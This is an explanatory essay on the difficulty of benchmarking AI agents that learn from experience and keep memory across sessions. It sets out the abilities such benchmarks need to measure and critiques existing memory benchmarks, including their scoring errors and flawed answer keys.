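# Why it is hard to build benchmarks for AI systems that learn from experience and persist across sessions

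## What it means for an AI system to learn from experience and persist

Continual learning is the ability of an AI system to get better at its work over time by keeping and using what it has experienced, without losing what it could already do. People do this in any new job, but the large language models behind current AI assistants do much less of it. A company trains the model on an enormous body of text and practice tasks, then releases it with its internal settings fixed, so the system has to store anything it learns afterwards outside those settings. It is hard to measure how well a system does this because researchers designed most AI tests for systems that stay the same from the first question to the last.

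A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Usually, an evaluator gives the system a task, scores the answer, erases everything the system saw or wrote before the next task, and reports the average score at the end. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) cites GAIA, a well-known benchmark for AI assistants, as a typical case. Resetting the system makes the order of the tasks irrelevant and lets the evaluator run them all at once. But suppose a hundred tasks depend on the same undocumented quirk in some piece of software, and finding the quirk takes an hour. A system that starts afresh each time has to find it a hundred times, and its average score is the same whether or not it would have remembered the quirk without the resets.

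Leaving the memory in place doesn't fix this if the benchmark still reports only the average. Two systems might each attempt four equally hard tasks in a row. One fails the first two and passes the last two, and the other does the reverse. Both score 50%, although the first may have learned something and the second may have stored something that misled it. The keynote abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) describes the wider problem that many existing techniques for evaluating models, and for making them behave as intended, assume a single base model that doesn't change.

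### Weights, context and persistent state

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code. For example, a developer might ask one on Monday to fix a bug in her company's billing software. The tests keep failing, and the agent takes forty minutes to discover that they need a local database running. It fixes the bug, and she closes the window. On Tuesday she asks the same agent to add an export function to the same codebase. Whether it loses another forty minutes depends on which of three places Monday's lesson ended up in.

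One is the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the neural network influences the others. Training adjusts the weights, but they stay frozen after a company deploys a leading model, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in January 2026. Praising the model in a chat doesn't change them. To store Monday's lesson in the weights, someone would have to train the model further on the record of Monday's work.

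The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the developer's instructions, the files it has opened, and error messages. From the fortieth minute on Monday, the lesson was in the context and the agent acted on it. In 2020, OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could learn this way, picking up a new task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. But the window is finite. By January 2026, several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The contents are also lost at the end of a session, a continuous stretch of work that ends when somebody clears or closes the model's working context.

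That leaves persistent state, which is whatever survives from one session to the next outside the weights, such as notes, memory files, stored skills and logs. It is stored by the harness, the software around the model that also gives it tools and manages its context. If the harness lets the agent write "start the database before running the tests" into a file on Monday and loads that file into the context on Tuesday, the agent saves the forty minutes. Transformer compares the arrangement to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Learning this way is roundabout because the agent has to notice the lesson, put it into words, find the words again and act on them, and it can fail at each step.

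This division is not always clear. Suppose that the agent had also added a script to the codebase that starts the database automatically. Tuesday's work would then go faster even with an empty memory file, because the script is part of the environment. The CLE Team likewise treats a record in an application as part of the environment, and a summary that the harness loads into the model's context as part of the agent. Google's Titans design is hard to classify for another reason. It runs a small memory module beside the main model, and the module adjusts its own weights during use while the main model stays frozen.

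### The update rule

The CLE Team put all these routes into one formula. Write θ for the model's weights, s for its persistent state and e for the experience available to learn from, which includes the agent's actions, their results and any feedback. An update rule U then produces new weights and a new state:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The index n counts learning updates, and a single task can contain several. When the weights are frozen, the rule can only change the state:

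Uₙ(θ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θ, sₙ₊₁)

In the billing example, s₀ is an empty memory file, e₀ is Monday's record of commands and errors, and s₁ is the file with the line about the database. The weights θ are the same on both days. If someone had trained the model on Monday's record overnight, θ would be different on Tuesday and the file could have stayed empty. An ordinary benchmark starts every task from θ₀ and s₀, so the rule U cannot affect the score, however good it is.

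Much of U lies in the harness rather than the model, so two products built on the same model can learn at different rates. A benchmark therefore has to test the whole learning system: the model, the harness and any means of retaining experience. In current products, U is partly a set of fixed procedures and partly the model's own judgement about what to write down. The CLE Team rank continual learning in five tiers of autonomy. At the lowest tier, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from and how it stores the result; at the next, the agent decides both. They place Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, both work agents, at the lowest tier, with signs of the next emerging.

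A change in s counts as learning only if it makes the agent more capable. An agent that logs every command it runs has a growing state, but if it never consults the log, it gets no better at its job. The CLE Team make the same point about benchmarks for automation assistants whose files and applications persist through a long workflow. They note that persistence gives continuity, but evaluators still have to show that the agent became more capable.

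Their own benchmark covers the frozen-weights case. It has 120 tasks of five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and it keeps its harness state from task to task. The best of 17 combinations of harness and model, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels, even with feedback after a failed attempt and a chance to revise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra each reached 33.17% in Codex. These scores are low for leading models in 2026, but a completion rate doesn't directly measure the rate of learning. It combines what the model could already do with what it learned during the benchmark, and failing one level also forfeits all the later levels of that task.

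### Catastrophic forgetting

One reason companies don't retrain their models every night on the day's work is catastrophic forgetting, a substantial loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. Research in 1989 showed that when neural networks were trained on one task after another, new learning could overwrite old.

This happens because a network uses the same weights for many skills. In the smallest possible case, a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. Task A requires w = 2, and the network first learns this value. Task B requires w = −1. Training on B then moves the weight to −1, and the network can no longer do task A, because nothing in B's examples keeps w at 2. A real network has billions of weights and often has room for both tasks, but plain training on B still optimizes only for B.

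Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, penalising changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, or freezing the old weights and adding a small set of new ones. The last approach suits small adjustments better than large new skills. Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger language models. But Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind one of his group's algorithms. He may be right, but all 17 systems in the CLE Team's comparison ran with frozen weights.

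Freezing the weights prevents this kind of forgetting, but a system can still lose information when its context is summarised. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel found that once the harness had compressed his conversation with Claude Code into a summary, Claude Code would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together. The summary had left out the explanation for the optimisation.

### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

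That complaint comes from *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), the essay that made continual learning a subject of public debate (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all areas). Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He rated them five out of ten at tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. A human editor notices small things and gets better over six months, whereas a model lost what it had picked up about his taste at the end of each session. He called this a "huge huge problem" and compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

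A model can be skilled at a task without being able to learn to do it better. By February 2026, for example, Patel thought models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips, but he still hired people because he had no way of helping a model improve.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar view by a different argument. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that a human isn't an AGI either, if the term means something that can do every job from the start. People lack a huge amount of knowledge and "rely on continual learning" instead. He pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He also thinks today's models generalise far worse than people, and that this may help explain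 why they do so well on tests but have so much less effect on the economy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees. When Kantrowitz (2025) put Patel's complaint to him in July 2025, Amodei answered that AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. Ten million Nobel laureates who couldn't absorb another textbook, he argued, would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He also expected scale "plus a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve the problem, as it had solved the problem of reasoning. In February 2026 he told Patel there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His colleague Sholto Douglas had gone further, predicting that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) still described continual learning as a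 future development, and still doubted that systems restricted to passing notes from session to session could do whole jobs as well as people.

The two sides disagree most directly about coding. Amodei said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't worked at the company for a year, because the model gets what it needs by reading the codebase. Patel replied that code is a special case because a codebase is already an external memory, and few other jobs have one. That seems right, so success in software can't settle the question for video editing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised another objection in a comment on Patel's 2025 essay. He argued that on most useful tasks, models are held back because they get confused or are poor at carrying out long pieces of work, not because they can't learn on the job.

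Amodei's reply about codebases includes a third position, that weight updates may never be needed. If employees take six months to become useful, a model could hold those six months of experience in its context window. Amodei reckons that a million tokens can already hold days of human learning, and he regards longer windows as an engineering problem. Patel set out this argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* in June 2026, and rejected it. The data that a model must hold in memory for its context grows with everything it learns from every user, which he thinks can't scale. People compress what they learn, and he believes this helps them generalise. Users also report that models get worse as the context fills up, which Amodei attributes partly to training models on short contexts and then serving them with long ones.

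These arguments are about jobs and revenue, but each also has implications for test results. An evaluator could give an AI system a series of related tasks that would occupy a new employee for some months. The system would do the series twice, once keeping everything it stores and once, as a control, with its state erased before each task. If Patel and Sutskever are right, the system with its notes should start above the employee, pull slightly ahead of the control and then level off, while the employee keeps improving and eventually overtakes it. It should fall furthest behind where lessons are hard to put into words, such as an editor's feel for an audience. Sutskever's view of generalisation also implies that the notes should help with near-repeats of old tasks and much less with altered ones.

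If Amodei and Douglas are right, the system should outperform its control by a wider margin with each generation of models. But if broad training works as well as Amodei expects, the control could do so well that experience adds little. A small difference between the two could then mean either that the system can't learn or that it had nothing left to learn.

Testing the long-context argument requires a different comparison, between a system that keeps its whole history in the context window and one that trains on the same history. If the argument is right, the first system should perform as well as the second as the history grows from days to months. Patel would expect the first to fall behind at some point, though he gives no figure for when. A series of tasks that fits in one million-token window would never reach that point, so it could not show which view is right.

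## Choosing which abilities to measure separately

"Learning from experience" covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others. Patel's complaint about the lost optimisation concerns keeping a lesson, while Sutskever's doubts about generalisation concern applying one somewhere new. A benchmark designer has to decide which abilities to score separately before writing any tasks, because only certain kinds of task reveal each ability.

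Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Each job is a separate session, and the agent keeps a file of notes between jobs. Under an undocumented rule in the shop's software, a refund above £200 goes through only if the agent enters a manager's code in the reference field. Without the code, the form returns a vague error. On its first large refund, the agent needs six attempts to work this out. It writes the rule down and gets every later large refund right first time. Then a customer wants to exchange a £300 coat. The exchange form follows the same rule, but the agent again needs six attempts. An evaluator who tested the agent only on refunds would call it an excellent learner, while one who trained it on refunds and tested it on exchanges would conclude that it had learned nothing.

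### Eight abilities and their signs

Speed of acquisition is how little experience a system needs to improve. An evaluator can count the attempts, tasks or tokens the system takes to reach a set standard, and compare that with the count for the control, whose memory is wiped before every task. The control would need about six attempts on every large refund. The evaluator has to track progress after each job, because a system that finds the rule on the first refund can end with the same score as one that finds it on the tenth.

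Retention means keeping a lesson usable after later tasks. If the refund agent does thirty unrelated jobs and still beats its control on the next large refund, it has retained the rule. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for judging memory by its effect on later actions, splits retention into four gates. The note about the manager's code has to stay in the file (preservation), enter the model's context when a large refund comes in (access), influence what the agent does (utilisation) and improve the result (effect). Finding the note in the file only shows preservation. Asking the agent whether large refunds need a code isn't enough either. *DolphinBench* (2026) points out that a direct question signals to the system that it should look up a fact, and that recognising this need is the hardest step.

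The evaluator should also measure improvement right after the lesson. Otherwise, an agent that never learned the rule looks like one that forgot it. The evaluator should test the effects of elapsed time and intervening work separately, because they can affect memory differently. A note in a text file doesn't degrade over a week unless the harness weakens old notes on a schedule, but thirty other jobs may add newer notes that make it harder to find.

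Transfer is using what the system learned on one task to do better on a different one, and how different the tasks are matters a lot. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* separates near-duplicates of an old task, unseen variants from the same family, and distinct tasks that share some structure. For the refund agent, these might be another £250 refund, a large refund on a gift card, and the exchange. *PlugMem* (2026) tests transfer to unseen variants. The agent builds its memory on one example of each type of web task, then attempts other examples of the same types with writing to memory largely disabled.

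Transfer can also be negative. *EvoMemBench* (2026), which tested memory systems using the model DeepSeek-V3.2, found fairly steady positive transfer between tool-use tasks. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, transfer was less stable and more often neutral or harmful.

Revision is giving up a lesson that has become false. Suppose the shop raises the limit to £500 and the form now rejects a code on anything smaller. This is drift, a change in the environment that makes some earlier lessons false. The evaluator can count how many jobs pass before the agent reacts, how many more it takes to recover, and how long it keeps following the outdated lesson. It also matters whether the agent damages other lessons while correcting this one, such as by deleting a note about partial refunds.

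Revision is hard partly because an outdated note still looks useful. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) observes that obsolete knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and can remain closely related in meaning to the task, so a search will keep finding it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* cites evidence that models can state that a fact has changed and still answer using the old one. The evaluator therefore has to watch what the agent does, for example when it handles a £300 refund.

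Interference is harm that stored experience does to performance on other tasks. The refund agent might start putting the manager's code on £30 refunds, which sends them all to manual review. The lesson it learned is still true, but the agent has applied it too widely. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that a relevant memory can still mislead because it has a different scope or conflicts with current evidence. To measure resistance to interference, the designer needs tasks that the control can already do. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory for coding agents, has 133 tasks for detecting improvement and 50 for detecting damage. If a memory system fixed ten tasks in the first group and broke ten in the second, the average over all 183 wouldn't change.

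Skill with unfamiliar tools is a special case of acquisition. It deserves its own score because the agent has to discover how a tool behaves by using it, whereas a customer can tell the agent a preference directly. The evaluator needs a tool that behaves differently from any public tool, and can then track whether failed calls become rarer over successive jobs. Success on the first job may only mean that the agent read the manual carefully. EvoMemBench also gives some reason to separate tool use from other domains, because memory systems that retrieve past records had the best average rank in tool use, while general long-term memory systems did best in web search.

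An agent can resume unfinished work without learning anything it could use after the task ends. Suppose the refund agent's session closes after it has made 22 of 40 payments. If the next session starts over, 22 customers will be refunded twice. The evaluator counts repeated and missing steps and checks the final state of the accounts. An agent that keeps a simple progress file might get a perfect score even if it never gets better at refunds.

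Resource use per unit of improvement is the extra tokens, time or money divided by the gain, which is the system's score with its experience minus its score in the memory-wiped control. If notes add 20,000 tokens to each job and raise the success rate by ten percentage points, each point takes 2,000 tokens per job. A smaller file that adds 4,000 tokens for eight points uses 500 per point and may be the better choice. The ratio has no useful meaning when the gain is zero or negative, so a benchmark should also report resource use and gain separately. According to *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), memory benchmarks rarely report token use or latency.

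### Stability and plasticity

Systems that are better at retention are often worse at revision. Stability is the tendency to keep old lessons, which a frozen model does completely. Plasticity is the readiness to take in new ones. The network with a single weight was entirely plastic, since training on task B wiped out what it had learned from task A.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* argues that storing lessons in external memory changes the dilemma without resolving it. Adding a note to a file doesn't erase the earlier ones, but it can make them harder to retrieve. Suppose the harness loads the ten notes that best match the current job. The note about the manager's code might rank third among twelve notes and fifteenth among two hundred. At fifteenth, it is still on the disk, but the agent never sees it. The paper calls this functional forgetting.

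The agent also needs a policy for when to abandon a lesson. Suppose the refund form fails at random on 5% of large refunds, even when the agent does everything right. An agent that drops its rule after one failure will drop a correct rule about ten times in 200 large refunds. If it waits for two failures in a row, the expected number falls to about 200 × 0.05² = 0.5, and with three in a row it falls to 0.025. But when the shop really does change the rule, an agent that waits for three failures will fail three jobs before it reacts, instead of one.

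Which agent scores higher depends on how often the designer changes the rule. If the rule never changes, the patient agent does better. If it changed every five jobs, the patient agent would fail three of every five and the hasty agent one, ignoring the random failures. A single average over both kinds of task therefore partly measures how often the designer chose to change the rules. Reporting scores on changed and unchanged rules separately avoids this.

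An agent can reduce the trade-off between stability and plasticity. If it resubmits the form once before changing its notes, it can often tell a glitch from a new rule, which improves both. It can also mark the old rule as expired and keep it in case the shop changes back. But many harnesses offer little help with this. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) compared nine software frameworks for building agents and found that none had built-in support for controlled revision of stored knowledge. With the same model, overall memory scores ranged from 6.1% to 23.8%.

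### What the published schemes leave out

The most developed scheme is probably that of MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They drew four abilities from memory research and cognitive science:

- Accurate retrieval is finding the right piece of stored information for a question.
- Test-time learning is picking up a new skill or behaviour during use, without further training.
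- Long-range understanding is combining information spread over 100,000 tokens or more.
- Selective forgetting is revising or removing stored information when new evidence contradicts it.

The agent receives a long text in pieces, with instructions to memorise each one, and answers questions at the end. The results show why scoring abilities separately is useful. All three systems below use the same model, GPT-4o-mini, but differ in how they handle the history.

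| How the system uses its history | Retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps as much as fits in the context window | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Searches it by keyword (BM25) | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 | 41.5 |
| Searches a structured store (HippoRAG-v2) | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.6 |

The structured store and the context window have overall scores within a point of each other, but the structured store scores 16 points higher on retrieval and 13 points lower on test-time learning. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well systems perform in late 2026.

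Two of the four abilities have names that are broader than what their tasks test. One is test-time learning, where the agent reads labelled examples, such as bank customers' messages sorted into 77 types, and then labels new ones. It also recommends films after reading thousands of turns of conversation about them. The agent never gets feedback on an attempt and tries again. A reviewer for the conference ICLR called the name "a bit of a misnomer" for learning from a long context. Hu and colleagues replied that the agent has to infer a rule and apply it to new cases, and that a loop of action and feedback would add noise and mix memory with reasoning. That is a fair reason for a simpler test, and the agents did use the examples, since they scored much lower without them. But a single score taken after all the examples doesn't measure how quickly the agent learns.

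In the selective forgetting test, the agent reads pairs of contradictory facts and has to use the newer one in each pair. According to the instructions, each fact has a serial number and higher numbers are newer. This removes the hardest part of the refund agent's problem, which is noticing that the rule has changed. Length also affects the score. On questions that combined several facts, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 80% with 6,000 tokens of history to 14% with 32,000. A low score at full length could therefore reflect weak reasoning over long texts as much as a failure to revise.

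MemoryAgentBench also leaves out resumption and tool use, because all its tasks are questions about text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compared it with three other memory benchmarks and found that only MemoryAgentBench tested forgetting and only MemoryArena had tasks that required action. None of the four could therefore show whether an agent stops acting on an outdated lesson.

AgentMemoryBench comes closer to the list above. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* describes five modes that measure improvement, retention, forgetting, generalisation and the resolution of conflicting knowledge. The tasks include coding, web use, household simulation and long conversations. The benchmark also divides an agent's memory into system memory, which is reusable experience of how to do tasks, and personal memory, which covers the user's preferences.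 The manager's code would belong to system memory, and the shop owner's dislike of exclamation marks to personal memory. Because the benchmark can interleave tasks that draw on each kind of memory, it can show whether one kind crowds out the other, which separate tests would miss. None of the five modes measures cost or the ability to resume unfinished work.

*Continual Learning Exam* sorts by what an agent learns, listing five forms of reusable knowledge: tools and skills, data dependency (earlier findings and files that later work needs), strategy, user context and domain knowledge. The list is a useful checklist for task writers, because a sequence that exercises only user preferences can't support a claim about strategy. But an agent can acquire, retain, transfer or fail to revise each of the five forms, so a full description would need a grid of the forms against the eight abilities.

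The CLE Team's five tiers of autonomy describe how independent a system is, which need not match how fast it improves. A refund agent with a well-designed fixed rule for taking notes could easily learn faster than one that makes its own poor choices about what to write down. The two lowest tiers separate fixed rules from the agent's own judgement. At the third, a system adapts its way of learning to unfamiliar domains without a new procedure from a human designer. At the fourth, it plans and carries out investigations of a research problem it is given, and at the fifth it also chooses the problems. Each tier requires everything below it, so there is no obvious place for a system that designs good experiments but relies on fixed rules for its notes.

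Luo and colleagues classify memory designs into three stages: storage, reflection and experience. In storage, the system keeps records of its work almost unchanged. In reflection, it goes back over a single record to correct or criticise it. In experience, it compares many similar records and extracts rules much shorter than the records. The refund agent's log of six attempts would be storage, and a note that the failed attempts lacked a code would be reflection. A rule that any payment above £200 needs a code, drawn from both refunds and exchanges, would be experience. They conclude that existing datasets mainly test storage and reflection, and that no unified benchmark covers all three stages.

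This identifies a gap well, but a later stage doesn't guarantee better behaviour. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* cites one study in which repeated rewriting by a language model first improved a memory and then degraded it, while raw records remained competitive, and another in which raw records harmed later tasks but abstract lessons didn't. So the evaluator still has to measure transfer directly. The three stages also don't treat revision separately, although Luo and colleagues consider changing environments one of the main reasons memory designs have developed.

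### How many abilities to score

Scoring more abilities separately describes a system more fully, but each score then rests on fewer tasks. Suppose a designer is limited to 120 pass-or-fail tasks and a system passes about half of them. If the results are independent, the standard error of the overall score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is about 4.6 percentage points. If the designer divides the tasks equally among eight abilities, each score rests on 15 tasks and has a standard error of about 13 points, so only very large differences between systems would be distinguishable from chance.

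Running costs make this worse. *MemDev-Bench* compared 29 additional memory systems on 150 tasks, running each system once. Only 30 of those tasks were for detecting damage, so each was worth 3.3 points of the damage-detection score.

The abilities also depend on one another. An agent can't transfer a lesson that it hasn't retained, retain one that it never acquired, or revise one that it doesn't hold. MemoryAgentBench's four dimensions therefore measure different things but can't be fully independent, although *CMI-Mem* (2026), a paper on training systems to manage their memory, calls them "orthogonal". Two systems might each apply 20% of their lessons to new kinds of task, one by retaining a quarter of its lessons and transferring 80% of those, the other by retaining all of them and transferring 20%. Their transfer scores would be identical, but the first system needs better storage and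 the second needs better generalisation.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning* goes further and proposes that the weakest of its four gates limits overall retention, so improving an earlier gate may not help. This is a hypothesis, and the paper's experiments address only part of it. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. When the system had stored the whole history, letting it read 2,048 tokens of that history per question instead of 512 raised its score by 3.82 points. When it had stored only an eighth, the same change added only 0.89 points, because reading more of the stored history can't recover answers that are no longer in it.

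One response is to score transfer only on lessons that the system demonstrably retained. This distinguishes the two systems in the example, but it favors a system that retains only its easiest lessons, because its transfer test is then easier. Also reporting transfer over all lessons makes this bias visible.

The designer can also measure several abilities with one sequence of tasks. If the refund agent meets a large refund early, another after thirty jobs, then an exchange, and then a changed limit, its responses give evidence on acquisition, retention, transfer and revision, respectively. The ordinary jobs in between can reveal interference, and the harness can log the resources every job uses without extra tasks. Other researchers use similar categories. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning* measures retention, adaptation and transfer, and *AI Meets Brain* (2025) groups memory benchmarks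 by fidelity, dynamics and generalisation. Unfamiliar tools and interrupted work need their own tasks, so they are the natural ones to cut when the budget is short, unless the system will depend on them in use. For example, the ability to resume interrupted work might matter most for an agent that pays out refunds in batches of forty.

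## What tests of recall and of single tasks leave out

An evaluator who has chosen which abilities to test may not need a new benchmark, because an existing one might already cover them. To check, she can imagine two systems that differ in only one ability and ask whether they could score differently on it. For example, one refund agent might keep its note about the manager's code while an otherwise identical agent loses it. If the two would always get the same score, the benchmark doesn't measure retention.

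### Benchmarks of independent tasks

Most agent benchmarks consist of separate tasks. In GAIA, an assistant answers questions that take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating, and the evaluator compares its short final answer with a reference. In SWE-bench, a coding agent receives a codebase and a report of a problem in it. The agent edits the code, and automated tests determine whether the edit works. The score on both is the percentage of tasks the agent gets right.

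The two refund agents would tie on tests like these, because the evaluator erases their notes before every task. Retention, transfer between tasks, revision, resistance to interference and the ability to resume work therefore can't affect the score. Quick learning and skill with a new tool can affect it, but only within a single task. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even within a task, the agent needs no persistent memory if the task's history fits in its context window.

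Switching off the resets doesn't make such a benchmark a test of learning. In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) note that two widely used agent benchmarks, WebArena and AgentBench, run many tasks in parallel and in no fixed order. An agent that kept its notes would therefore reach the fiftieth task with different experience on every run. Even if the order were fixed, the first forty-nine tasks might contain nothing useful for the fiftieth.

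### Questions about long conversations

Other tests examine persistent state directly by giving the system a long record of past conversations and then asking it questions about them. The best-known examples are LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025).

LoCoMo has ten long conversations between pairs of people, with dated messages and captioned images. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, count 1,540 ordinary questions about single facts, combinations of facts, dates, or inferences that also need general knowledge. *ATANT v1.1* (2026), a critique of memory tests, counts another 446 that the conversations don't answer and the system should decline. LongMemEval has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. They cover what either of them said, the user's preferences, dates, facts from several sessions, and facts that changed.

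One LoCoMo question is "What pets does Melanie have?", and the reference answer is "Two cats and a dog." The memory system in *Synthius-Mem* (2026) replied, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." That is correct, but its score depends on the scoring rule. The original LoCoMo paper used F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's words that match the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the system produced). Counting every word, 5 of the system's 13 words match, and they include all 5 words of the reference:

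F1 = 2 × (5/13 × 5/5) / (5/13 + 5/5) ≈ 0.56

The false answer "Two cats and a bird" would score 0.80. *ATANT v1.1* reports that LoCoMo's largest category is scored by looking for the reference answer as an unbroken string, a rule that would give the correct reply 0.

Most recent papers therefore use a language model as the judge. *MemMachine* (2026), for example, still reports word overlap but treats the judge's score as the main result. The evidence on how well judges work is mixed. In *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), judge models agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.3% of 150 LoCoMo answers. But in Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), the commonly used judge GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.81% of deliberately wrong answers that stayed on the right topic. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name, but accepted most of the vague answers.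 Both findings can be right because the first study tested ordinary answers and the second tested answers designed to fool the judge. However, a system that finds the right conversation but misses the detail will tend to produce this kind of vague answer.

The reference answers also contain mistakes. Penfield Labs found 99 errors in the 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. In one, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives the date of the Sunday. Another answer names a model of Ferrari that appears only in a hidden search string, which no memory system receives. A separate human check in *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 wrong answers among 314 questions, or about 6%. *Mnemosyne* (2025) reports that the judge rejected several valid answers because they differed from the key. In one case from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), two human graders rejected a correct answer that the judge accepted after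 checking the dialogue.

If 6.4% of the answer key is wrong, a perfectly accurate system with a strict judge would score about 93.6%. The best published scores are now slightly higher. *Synthius-Mem* claims 94.4%. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues reported 93.70% for their own system, RAW-RAG, and 93.05% for the next-best system, EverMemOS. Both used GPT-4.1-mini to answer the questions. Scores above 93.6% presumably include some credit for repeating the key's mistakes or for answers that the judge should have rejected. RAW-RAG's lead over EverMemOS is ten questions, about a tenth of the number of disputed answers. On LongMemEval, RAW-RAG scored 87.53% and Memora 87.40%, a difference of less than one question in 500. Penfield, in *Proposal*, calculates that 56% of the comparisons between systems on individual LoCoMo categories are indistinguishable from noise.

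Companies that sell memory software also dispute each other's scores. Zep criticised its competitor Mem0 for reporting about 68% on LoCoMo when, by Mem0's own figures, giving the model the whole conversation achieved about 73%. Zep has an interest in making this criticism, but Bao and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction, with 64.20% for Mem0 and 80.60% for the whole conversation. Another company, AutoMem, found two faults in its own scoring code. Correcting how the code compared dates raised its score on questions about dates from 22.2% to 92.06%. The code had also awarded 100% on the unanswerable questions because it checked each reply against an empty reference, which matches anything. A LoCoMo score is therefore hard to interpret without the code that produced it.

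Even with perfect scoring, these tests would leave out most of the abilities on the evaluator's list. RAW-RAG can lead both tests without improving at anything. It cuts the history into passages of 256 tokens, finds the 128 closest in meaning to the question, uses a second model to pick the best 15, and gives those to the model that answers. It never summarises, corrects or deletes anything, and it draws no lessons from what it stores.

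These tests leave out much of what it takes to revise a memory. Mem0 can update and delete its stored facts, but Bao and colleagues found that these operations made up only 4.39% of the 33,902 decisions it made on LoCoMo about what to write. When they disabled both operations, its accuracy rose from 67.36% to 69.42%. LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, according to Zep. LongMemEval does, and RAW-RAG scored 91.03% on them by showing the answering model both the old and the new statement with their dates. That is useful, but as in MemoryAgentBench's test of selective forgetting, the system can read each change in the history, whereas the refund agent would have to discover it.

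Penfield Labs object that LongMemEval-S, the commonly used version, is really a test of the context window, because each history is about 115,000 tokens long and fits in a current model's window. This is partly right, but when Bao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini the whole history, it scored only 65.60%, 22 points lower than with the 15 selected passages. Fitting a history into the window doesn't ensure that the model uses it well, although stronger models may narrow the gap.

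### Sequences assembled from familiar tasks

StreamBench, released in 2024, was an early attempt to measure improvement itself. A system works through a stream of similar tasks and keeps its state throughout. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two of these streams in October 2026. In one, the system diagnoses patients, and in the other it chooses among 50 programming interfaces. After each answer, it sees whether it was right and what the reference answer was. The score is the average accuracy over the first 150 tasks of each stream, so a system that learns early scores higher than one that learns late.

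Zeng and colleagues tested several memory systems, including their own, Hippocam, with the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Their tests included LoCoMo, with its unanswerable questions, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments in which the systems first practised on a series of tasks.

| System | ScienceWorld (%) | StreamBench (%) | LoCoMo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added memory | 66.9 | 69.0 | not reported |
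| Mem0 | 58.6 | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Letta | 71.2 | 81.3 | 51.7 |
| A-Mem | 87.2 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
| ACE | 91.9 | 75.0 | 22.5 |
| Hippocam | 81.9 | 81.7 | 77.6 |

ACE, which writes a playbook of lessons from its work, had the best ScienceWorld score but nearly the worst LoCoMo score. It answered none of LoCoMo's ordinary questions correctly and declined all the unanswerable ones, which make up 22.5% of the total. Mem0 did far better on LoCoMo, but on ScienceWorld it scored below the agent with no added memory. Recall scores would therefore have been a poor guide to which of these two systems learns from experience. This is only one experiment, and the researchers had to adapt some systems to tests their designers had not considered, so ACE's zero on the ordinary questions probably understates what a modified version could recall.

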